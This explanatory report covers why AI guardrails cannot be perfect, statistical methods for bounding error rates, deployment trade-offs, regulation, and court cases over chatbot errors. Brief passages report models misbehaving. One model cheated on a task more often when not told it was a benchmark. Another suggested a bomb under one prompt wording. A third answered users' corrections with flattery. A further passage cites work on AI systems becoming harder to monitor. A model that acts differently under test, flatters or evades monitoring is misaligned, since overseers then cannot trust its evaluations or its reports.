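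If no algorithm can correctly classify every text as permitted or forbidden, every guardrail misclassifies infinitely many texts. If a guardrail made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would turn it into such an algorithm. A guardrail that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones, and one that passes every permitted text must also pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

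### Banned phrases, truth and programs

A program can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases. If a bank forbids its assistant to write "guaranteed return", a filter can block every text that contains the phrase. But the rule ignores meaning, so it is a poor match for what the bank wants. The filter will pass "you cannot lose money on this" and block "no honest adviser promises a guaranteed return".

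No program can pass every true statement and block every false one. Amer and colleagues prove this for arithmetic, meaning statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication and logical words such as "every" and "not". A program can check that 7 × 8 = 56, but it can't confirm a statement about every whole number by checking the numbers one by one, because the checking would never end. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic without also listing false ones. With a perfect truth filter, a program could do this by going through every statement in turn and printing those that the filter passes.

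Better models can prove more statements, but they can't remove this limit. Building the rule into the model doesn't remove it either, because a model that writes only true statements of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones. The proof doesn't apply to statements about numbers that use addition without multiplication, because an algorithm can decide whether those are true. It also doesn't apply to everyday facts such as birthdays. A filter can still fail on those because it may lack the fact, and missing facts are also the source of the bound on hallucination.

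Programs that a model writes raise a similar difficulty. Such a program might start a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation finishes. To decide whether the program is dangerous, a filter has to determine whether the calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

A monitor that watches a program run can stop it when it tries to delete a file, without knowing beforehand whether it will try. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be perfect if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. The monitor offers no such guarantee when the harm lies in a text, such as an email with a false claim, because it then has to judge the text before letting the program send it.

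### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply a minimum error rate for guardrails in practice. For any pattern of use, some finite set of texts makes up at least 99.9% of a model's output. A guardrail that passes only the permitted texts in this set would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. Such a guardrail exists for every rule, but there is no general method of building it for rules that no algorithm can decide.

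A low average error rate doesn't protect against people who search for the remaining errors. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit:

expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × attackers' success rate × loss per success

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed in generating forbidden text 5% of the time, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, even if the guardrail never fails for anyone else.

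Real systems also stop at some maximum length, so they can't write every text and the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. For a finite number of texts, a perfect guardrail always exists, because it could simply be a complete list of the forbidden ones. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could write the list. The theorem doesn't establish whether a shorter method could reach the same verdicts for a particular system. Amer and colleagues cite a result by Ball, Gluch and colleagues that, under assumptions from cryptography, there may be no efficient filter even where a perfect one exists.

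### Choosing a threshold that limits errors

An organisation may be able to promise with high confidence that a system will make few errors, even if it can't promise none. In selective generation, the system shows an answer only if the answer's uncertainty score is low enough. The threshold t discussed earlier depended on how bad a wrong answer would be, and it required a trustworthy probability. Here the threshold is set to keep errors within a limit. The score only has to rank answers reasonably well, because the organisation can use labelled examples to measure how often answers with a given score are wrong.

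Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out the procedure:

1. Collect questions like those the system will face, let it answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Give each answer an uncertainty score. Dong and Shinnou had the model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.
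3. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that would get through and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true share of errors, since a low share in the sample may be luck.
5. Choose the threshold that lets the most answers through while its upper limit stays within the agreed maximum. If there is none, report that the system can't meet the maximum.

For step 4 there is a simple formula, due to Wassily Hoeffding:

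upper limit = observed share of errors + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of answers that get through and γ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. If 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong and γ is 5%, the simple formula gives an upper limit of 6.9%. The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives about 4%. If the agreed maximum is 5%, this threshold would pass under the exact method but fail under the simple formula.

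The more thresholds a tester tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance. For the guarantee to hold, the tester has to fix the list of thresholds in advance and divide γ among them. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and the exact limit in the example rises to just under 5%.

Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on seven older open models. They randomly split the questions in half 100 times, each time using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. The table shows results with the exact method on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

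| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Questions answered with a 5% limit | With a 10% limit | With a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 66% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 39% | 61% | 87% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 4% | 13% | 65% |

For Vicuna with a 5% error limit, the procedure found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 trials. In those 14, an average of 5.5% of the accepted answers were wrong. When a model can barely meet a limit, the thresholds that pass tend to do so by chance. The guarantee allows for some of this because a trial that finds no threshold counts as a success.

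The experiments also depart from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the data as a threshold without dividing γ. They justify this by a method that tests thresholds in a set order, but that method has to stop at the first failure, and their procedure continues. Most of the measured error rates still stayed below the limits, but an organisation that wants the guarantee should divide γ.

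Conformal methods apply similar reasoning to sets of answers. Suppose a model scores every possible answer to a question, with higher scores for less likely answers, and a tester records the correct answer's score for each of 99 questions with known answers. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the 90th lowest of those 99 scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set has a 90% chance of including it. The set is useful if it is small, but a list of twelve possible doses would be little help to a patient.

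### How many test cases a promise needs

The exact method becomes simple when a test finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 cases this gives 0.6%. A team that has found no errors in 500 cases can't yet rule out 6,000 errors in a million answers. Stricter limits need many more cases:

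| Upper limit on the error rate | Cases needed, all without error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million |

Checking 2,995 cases at five minutes each takes about 250 hours, and checking 3 million takes about 250,000 hours. This kind of testing can therefore support guarantees about ordinary mistakes, but hardly ever about very rare disasters.

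Showing that a system's error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if none contains an error, and about 4,740 if one does. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A developer who wants to pass the test reliably needs a much better system or a larger sample.

The 95% confidence level applies to the test method, not to any one system. If a hundred systems all had error rates just above the limit, about five would pass by luck. The test cases also have to be independent. Five hundred questions about ten leaflets provide less information than five hundred that are each about a different leaflet. Similarly, a developer who corrects the mistakes and repeats the same questions learns little about how the system will handle new ones.

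### Average users and worst-served users

A limit on the average error rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose two banks' assistants each have an average error rate of 2%. One is wrong 2% of the time for every customer. The other is wrong 1% of the time for most customers, but 21% of the time for the 5% who write in a second language.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to limit other measures of harm as well as the average. One is value at risk, the level of harm that a chosen share of outputs, such as 92.5%, does not exceed. Another is conditional value at risk, the average harm among the worst cases. For the worst-served 5% of customers, it would be 2% at the first bank and 21% at the second. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures how unevenly the harm falls.

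One method chooses between prompts instead of thresholds. A developer writes several versions of the instructions that go to the model with every question and tests each version on the same sample. The developer then calculates an upper limit on the chosen measure for each version, discards the versions whose limit exceeds the agreed maximum, and picks the most useful of the rest.

Zollo and colleagues compared 20 prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 questions. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of the replies would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. The prompt that scored highest for helpfulness did not meet this requirement. Its instructions were to give accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, while those in the selected prompt were to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb when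 given the first prompt and declined when given the second. Few people could have predicted this from the wording, which is a good reason to test prompts.

In another experiment, on summaries of patients' questions, the prompt with the best average quality did not spread quality most evenly. A developer therefore has to decide how much average quality to give up for evenness.

None of these limits protects each individual, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge. A guarantee for a small group also requires enough cases from that group. A random sample of 500 of the second bank's customers would include about 25 who write in a second language. Even if the assistant made no mistakes with those 25, the upper limit on the error rate for that group would be 11%.

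### Where the promises fail

All these methods assume that the test cases resemble a random sample of future use. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that tests a system on another hospital's notes, with a different mix of illnesses. Suppose the system gets 6% of flu cases and 1% of other cases wrong. If flu makes up 5% of the test cases, the error rate is 1.25%. If it makes up 40% of cases in winter, the error rate rises to 3%, although the system has not changed. Updating the model can also make old test results out of date.

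Zollo and colleagues developed a correction for the first problem. It estimates how much more common each kind of question is in the new use, and resamples the old labelled data to match. They tried it on questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The uncorrected upper limit on median toxicity, calculated from ordinary questions, was 0.00078, but the actual figure was 0.00083. The corrected limit of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly 19 times the actual figure.

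The correction needs a sample of questions from the new use, and it assumes that the right answer to each question stays the same. It is little help against attackers, because nobody can sample their future questions. The median is also a weak measure of attackers' success, because it can stay low even if many replies are dangerous.

A guarantee about errors is also only as reliable as the method used to mark the answers. For TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program found it similar enough to the reference answer. A similarity measure can easily accept "born in 1967" when the reference answer is "born in 1961".

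If a grader misses a share m of the errors and never marks a right answer wrong, the true limit is

true limit = measured limit / (1 − m)

If a grader misses 30% of the errors, a guaranteed error rate of at most 1% becomes one of at most about 1.4%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which presents another way to make models abstain, warns that its results are not guarantees of correctness or safety.

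Accuracy is also harder to guarantee in long texts. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) points out that most research on uncertainty in generated text covers outputs of at most a few tokens. Small error rates per claim also add up, as the earlier spot-check examples showed. For a text with 50 claims to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others.

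He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, made the task easier by giving models the exact claims to include. The models had to write a text that contained all of those claims and no others. The average number of claims per text ranged from about 12 to 50, depending on the task. Even the best models succeeded in no more than 30% of cases. When they could leave claims out but not add any, the best result was at most 70%. The leading models in the test were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do much better. Training a small open model for the task raised its average score from 69% to 91% on a measure that counts both missing and added claims.

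Withholding a whole text because of a few doubtful claims also discards the reliable ones. In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues scored long answers for both factuality and helpfulness. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its score from 65.6 to 30.2. Training it to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to base its answer on the reliable steps, raised the score to 69.1. A model can also be vaguer where it is unsure, for example by writing "in the 1980s" instead of "in 1987". These methods improve long texts, but they don't by themselves guarantee an error rate.

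A test is a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a tentative experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. Monitoring models in use may not fully make up for this, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

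### Rules that state an error rate

Amer and colleagues propose that rule-makers stop writing "the system must never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. The rule should instead specify how often the system may be wrong, in what use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the cases it gets wrong.

A pharmacy might start with the rule that its assistant must never state a wrong dose. It could make the rule testable by requiring 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the answers to its own patients contain a wrong dose. Pharmacists would check a random sample of last month's answers, and the pharmacy would repeat the test whenever the model or the mix of questions changed. It would set a separate limit for wrong doses given to hired testers who try to trick the assistant, because a sample of ordinary questions provides no evidence about how the assistant responds to tricks.

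The rule should also limit how often the assistant withholds a correct answer. Otherwise the pharmacy could comply by blocking every question about doses. Amer and colleagues stress that blocking a text can also be unsafe, since it may be a warning that someone needed.

The rule can stay absolute when the harm lies in an action. The pharmacy can forbid the assistant from sending a prescription without a pharmacist's approval, and a program can enforce this perfectly if every prescription has to pass through it. This guarantees that a pharmacist approved each prescription, but not that they checked the dose.

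## Deciding whether and how to deploy a system

Because nobody can guarantee that every answer will be correct, an organisation has to weigh the likely benefit of a system against the likely harm. The result depends on the use as much as on the model. A model that is good enough to draft a newsletter may be too unreliable to advise on drug doses.

### Sorting uses by two questions

How much does an error cost, and how cheaply can someone catch it before it does harm? The answers give four cases.

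| | Errors are cheap to catch | Errors are hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs little | Use the system freely and let the reader check (rewording an email) | Use it directly, let it abstain and check a sample (summarising a long meeting for colleagues who missed it) |
| An error costs a lot | Use it for drafts and check each one before anyone acts on it (quoting a statute in a letter) | Don't use it for the answer; give it a narrower task that someone can check, such as finding documents (judging whether chest pain can wait) |

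The boundaries between these cases follow from the net-value formula. Let b be the benefit of using the system for one text, e its error rate and H the cost of an error that someone acts on. A check costs c and catches a share d of the errors. Using the system without a check is worthwhile if

b > e × H

and using it with a check is worthwhile if

b > c + e × (1 − d) × H

Suppose each text brings a benefit of $10 and 2% of unchecked texts contain an error. If an error costs $100, errors cost $2 per text on average, so the system is worth using. If an error costs $5,000, the average rises to $100 per text, far more than the benefit. In that case, a check that costs $3 per text and catches 95% of errors would reduce the total cost to $8 per text, making the system worth using again. If the check caught only half of the errors, the total would be $53 per text and the organisation should not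 use the system.

Which column applies to a use depends on who will read the text. A lawyer may see in seconds that a lease clause is void, but the tenant who has to sign it can't. Stein's essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, which credits three AI tools as helpers, describes two ways such a reader fails. Some readers don't know what a good answer looks like, and some get no signal that anything has gone wrong, so they never start to check. The essay offers no new data, but Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest the same.

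### The steps

1. Name the use, the people who will ask the questions and the people who will bear the errors. These groups can differ, as when a landlord uses a system to assess tenants. Google, in a safety guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, suggests interviewing both users and others whom the results may affect.
2. Price a wrong answer, a missing answer and a harmful answer in units of one right answer. The first price is the error penalty L, the second helps to set the confidence threshold t, and the third determines how strict a filter should be. A rough range is enough to start with.
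3. Write down the highest error rate you will accept, and only then test the system on real questions from your own users. Add questions from testers who try to make it do harm. Put the ordinary questions to whoever answers them now, so that you have something to compare.
4. Set the confidence threshold on one part of the test questions and measure the errors on the rest.
5. Choose who or what will check the output. Plant some known errors and count how many the checker finds.
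6. Limit the scope. Google considers narrow tasks, such as picking keywords out of a passage, less risky than open-ended ones. Remove any power the service doesn't need, such as the power to issue payments.
7. Tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, which questions it can't answer and how to reach a person.
8. Log every question and answer, with the source and the version of the model, and check a random sample each month. Complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.
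9. Decide in advance how many errors will stop the service, who has the authority to stop it and who will answer the questions in the meantime.

The limits may conflict, because a stricter limit on wrong answers usually means more missing answers. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends mapping such conflicts, setting a limit for each measure and recording the reasons. The record is useful mainly because a team that meant to accept 2% errors will be tempted, after six months of work on a system, to decide that 4% is fine.

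### A benefits office

Suppose a public office receives 10,000 questions a month about benefits such as housing support. Its staff have 1,400 hours a month to answer them and need 12 minutes per question, so they answer 7,000, and the people who asked the other 3,000 give up waiting. Staff get 95% of their answers right. All figures in this example are invented.

If the office wrongly tells people that they qualify, they waste an afternoon on a form, and the office discovers the mistake when it processes the form. If it wrongly tells people that they don't qualify, they may never apply, and nobody finds out. Suppose that, averaged over both kinds of mistake, a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so L = 9.

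The office considers two ways to use a system. In the first, the system drafts an answer to every question and gets 90% of them right. Staff spend eight minutes checking each draft, correct half of the errors and introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts. In the second, the system answers people directly when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to staff. It answers 65% of the questions, and 98% of those answers are right. The remaining 3,500 questions are harder than average, so staff need 18 minutes for each and get 90% right.

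| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Staff hours | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 6,650 | 350 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| Drafts checked by staff | 9,410 | 590 | 0 | 1,333 | 4,100 |
| Direct answers, with the rest to staff | 9,520 | 480 | 0 | 1,050 | 5,200 |

Direct answers score highest because staff spend their time where the system is weak. Checked drafts would score higher if staff corrected more than 61% of the errors. The office can measure that rate by planting errors in drafts and counting how many staff correct. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in their fact-checking experiment.

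The office makes the fewest mistakes without a system because it answers the fewest questions. If an unanswered question does no harm, having no system is best once L exceeds about 22. If an unanswered question does as much harm as a right answer does good, L must exceed about 45.

The office should also consider a fourth option, hiring more people. With another 600 hours a month, staff could answer all 10,000 questions and would get about 500 wrong, nearly the same number as with direct answers. Compared with a properly staffed office, the system mainly saves time, 950 hours a month. If the office compares the system only with its present queue, it will credit the system with a benefit that more staff would also bring.

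To set the threshold, the office has to consider what happens after an abstention. A member of staff answers instead and may also be wrong. Let a be the chance that staff get the question right, and w the cost of handing it over, including the wait, in units of one right answer. Abstaining is then worth v = a − (1 − a) × L − w. Putting this into the rule for abstentions that have a value of their own gives

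t = a − w/(1 + L)

If handing a question to staff costs nothing, the threshold is the staff's accuracy, however much harm a wrong answer does. Either the system or the staff will answer, so the question should go to whichever is more likely to be right. With a at 90% and w at 0.5, the threshold falls to 85%.

After setting the threshold on other questions, the office then tests the system on 1,500 past questions that senior staff have answered. The system answers 975 and gets 20 of them wrong, or about 2%. By the exact method, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than about 3%. At 3%, the total would be 545 wrong answers a month, still fewer than with checked drafts.

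The office still worries about wrong refusals because nobody reports them, so it doesn't let the system tell anyone that they don't qualify. If a quarter of the direct answers would have been refusals, staff take over about 1,600 more questions. These are easier and take about nine minutes each, which adds roughly 245 hours of work. The system must quote and link to the rule behind each answer it still gives.

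Each month staff check 400 randomly chosen direct answers. This takes about 80 hours, and the whole arrangement still fits within the 1,400 hours. At an error rate of 2%, they would expect to find eight errors. The office will stop direct answers if they find 15 or more, which would happen by chance in about 2% of months if the error rate were still 2%. If the rate rose to 5%, for instance because the rules had changed and the system still used the old ones, the office would have about a 90% chance of noticing at the first monthly check.

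### What official guidance asks for

NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, is a voluntary companion to its risk framework. NIST suggests setting minimum levels of performance when deciding whether to release a system, checking the sources and citations in its output before and after release, and setting criteria for switching it off. It also warns against judging how well a system works from anecdotes or narrow tests. These suggestions match several of the steps above, but NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own thresholds.

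The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act are binding and, under the Act's timetable, apply from August 2026. Companies that supply a chatbot have to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has to disclose that a machine generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A benefits office in the EU would have further duties if it used a system to assess who is eligible, because the Act classes that use as high-risk.

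The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires managerial lawyers to set clear policies on using generative AI. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, points out that the opinion gives no number for how much checking is enough. The amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Courts can be stricter about citations. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one US state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

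In its 2023 AI principles, the American Medical Association calls for specified points at which a person intervenes in any clinical decision that AI influences. The greater the possible harm to the patient, the earlier in the patient's care a doctor should apply their own judgement. The association also wants practices to tell patients when AI directly affects their care.

### Which advice has evidence behind it

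| Advice | Support |
|---|---|
| Test on your own questions | Experiments: a filter trained on one set of trivia questions worked less well on another |
| Let the system abstain | Experiments: all four leading models made fewer errors, though they also gave fewer right answers |
| Give people only the cases the system is unsure of | One large experiment, though not with professionals |
| Tell checkers soon afterwards what they missed | One experiment, which combined feedback with pay |
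| Warn users that the system may be wrong | Mostly convention: reminders with a small payment attached left most of the overreliance in place |
| Keep a human in the loop | Convention, unless someone has measured what the human catches |

"Keep a human in the loop" means that a person should review or approve what a system produces. This advice is very common, and both the EU's exception for reviewed text and the medical principles rely on it. But it doesn't specify how much time the person has, what they compare the text with or how many errors they find. In the fact-checking experiment, people who made every decision with the AI's help were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

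A recent case in Delaware illustrates how little human review can achieve. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who filed a brief with invented quotations from real judgments. When he learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and over 200 of his colleagues had received training under the firm's written rules on AI. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and imposed no penalty on the firm. The case shows that a reviewer can approve a text twice without comparing it with the source, though one case can't show how often training fails.

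Whether managers pay attention to errors may matter more than a reviewer's good intentions. Axios cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Reviewers also need a source other than the system to check its output against. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes, and the model often responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of a correction.

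An organisation can turn the convention into a control by specifying the check and measuring how well it works. For example, the rule could require a named person to compare every amount in a letter with the official rate table, allow them four minutes per letter, and require them to have found at least 90% of planted errors in the past quarter. If their score falls below 90%, the organisation gives them more time or stops sending the letters.

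### Who has been held responsible

Courts have so far mostly placed responsibility on whoever offered the text to others. The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. According to the chatbot, customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel.

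Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. This was a small-claims decision in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind other courts. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

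In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). Some of them had associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps, although none of the linked pages made that connection. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and barred Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

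Google had argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link, which is similar to Yuvaraj's argument about the effort of checking. They did not decide whether Google had to check a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, notes that the ruling was a temporary injunction, so it may not be final.

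Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google against a perfume maker that had objected to AI Overviews naming its brands next to cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that the summaries stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to its source, so Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. Although the cases involved different areas of law, a service that quotes and links its sources seems to run less legal risk than one that draws its own conclusions, and it is easier to check.

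In the United States, a court refused in July to dismiss Robby Starbuck's claim over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't settle whether Google is liable. Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026) cites the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company would then be responsible for its AI's summaries as if it had hired people to write them.

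By far the most cases come from lawyers and self-represented litigants who file invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, including a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had risen to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month.

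Not all of the 2,184 entries led to punishment. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, and the database records a professional sanction in 116 of them. In lawyers' cases with a monetary penalty, the median was $3,000, including awards of the other side's costs. Nobody can calculate from the totals how often AI leads to a false citation, because the number of filings that used AI without a problem is unknown. Greater use of AI, more errors and more vigilant judges could each explain part of the rise.

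Using a specialised product has not protected lawyers. In a case before a US appeals court in April 2026, the lawyer had used a research tool from a major legal publisher, and the court warned that such tools can still produce errors. In a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS found that the firms were overwhelmingly small or solo practices. Large firms may check more thoroughly or catch their errors before a judge does.

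How lawyers respond to an error can affect the penalty. One appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. An Oregon case cost more than $110,000, the largest sum for an American lawyer in the database. The court found that deleting the invented cases but keeping the claims they supported was a cover-up. When an organisation plans how to stop a service, it should therefore also decide whom it will tell about the errors, and how soon.

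Judges excused Moffatt and Google's users from checking the answers they received. They still expect lawyers to check generated text, because a lawyer who signs a brief presents its contents to the court, just as the airline presented its chatbot's answers to customers. A benefits office would be in the same position as the airline.

### The dispute over high-stakes use

Some people argue that withholding a system also does harm. If it is more accurate than what people would otherwise rely on, keeping it from them causes the errors it would have prevented. The 3,000 people who give up waiting for the benefits office don't appear in any log of mistakes, yet some of them lose money they were entitled to. On this view, a safety rule that counts only the system's own errors is biased towards withholding the system.

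Others would keep such systems out of high-stakes uses until developers can control them better, citing the scale of the errors and the lack of accountability for them. In an article on the Munich ruling, Bastian (2026) points out that 91% accuracy still means millions of wrong answers in a service as large as Google's. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that companies should be accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. Otherwise, the companies gain from every additional user while strangers bear the losses.

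People on both sides can want the same outcome and still disagree because they make different assumptions about the facts, such as what people would do without the system. The office could ring 200 of those who gave up and ask whether they found the answer elsewhere. If most did, the case for urgency is weak. The court cases don't show what people would do without a system. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most decisions about invented material involve people who represent themselves, who often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. They may have the most to gain from a good system, but they are also poorly placed to notice a bad answer.

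Caseworkers and a system also differ in how their errors are spread. Suppose a new rule affects 1,000 people a month. If each of 50 caseworkers has an independent 5% chance of misreading it, about 50 people get wrong advice. A system with the same 5% chance will probably advise everyone correctly, but if it misreads the rule, all 1,000 people get wrong advice. That is 20 times the average, which is the same for both. But the office can correct the system once for everyone, whereas it would have to find each mistaken caseworker. This makes the system safer only if someone finds the error quickly.

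Whether anyone finds an error depends partly on who has a reason to look. The rulings against Air Canada and Google weaken the claim that nobody is accountable for what these systems write, but both cases began with someone who knew that the text was wrong and could prove it. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt had a screenshot and a death certificate. Someone who believes a system that wrongly says they don't qualify for a benefit has no reason to complain, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to protect them.

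The fourth disagreement is about what happens to the people who answer questions now. The comparison in favour of direct answers assumed that staff would still take the hard questions. If the office later cut those jobs and let the system answer everything, the system would give 1,000 wrong answers a month. At L = 9, the office's score would fall to zero, compared with 3,500 without a system. Those who favour early use tend to assume that the staff will stay, while those who favour caution expect the office to cut their jobs to save money.

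The benefits office has a strong case for using the system early where the question is general, the answer quotes a rule and a person is available to handle the rest. It also has a strong case for waiting to use the system for refusals, because wrong refusals are harmful and hard to notice. But if the office waits "until control improves", it needs a test for improvement, or it may wait forever. It could let the system draft refusals without sending them, have staff decide the same cases independently, and have senior staff settle every disagreement and check a sample of the agreements. If the system made clearly fewer wrong refusals than the staff over a year, the office would have good reason to reconsider waiting.
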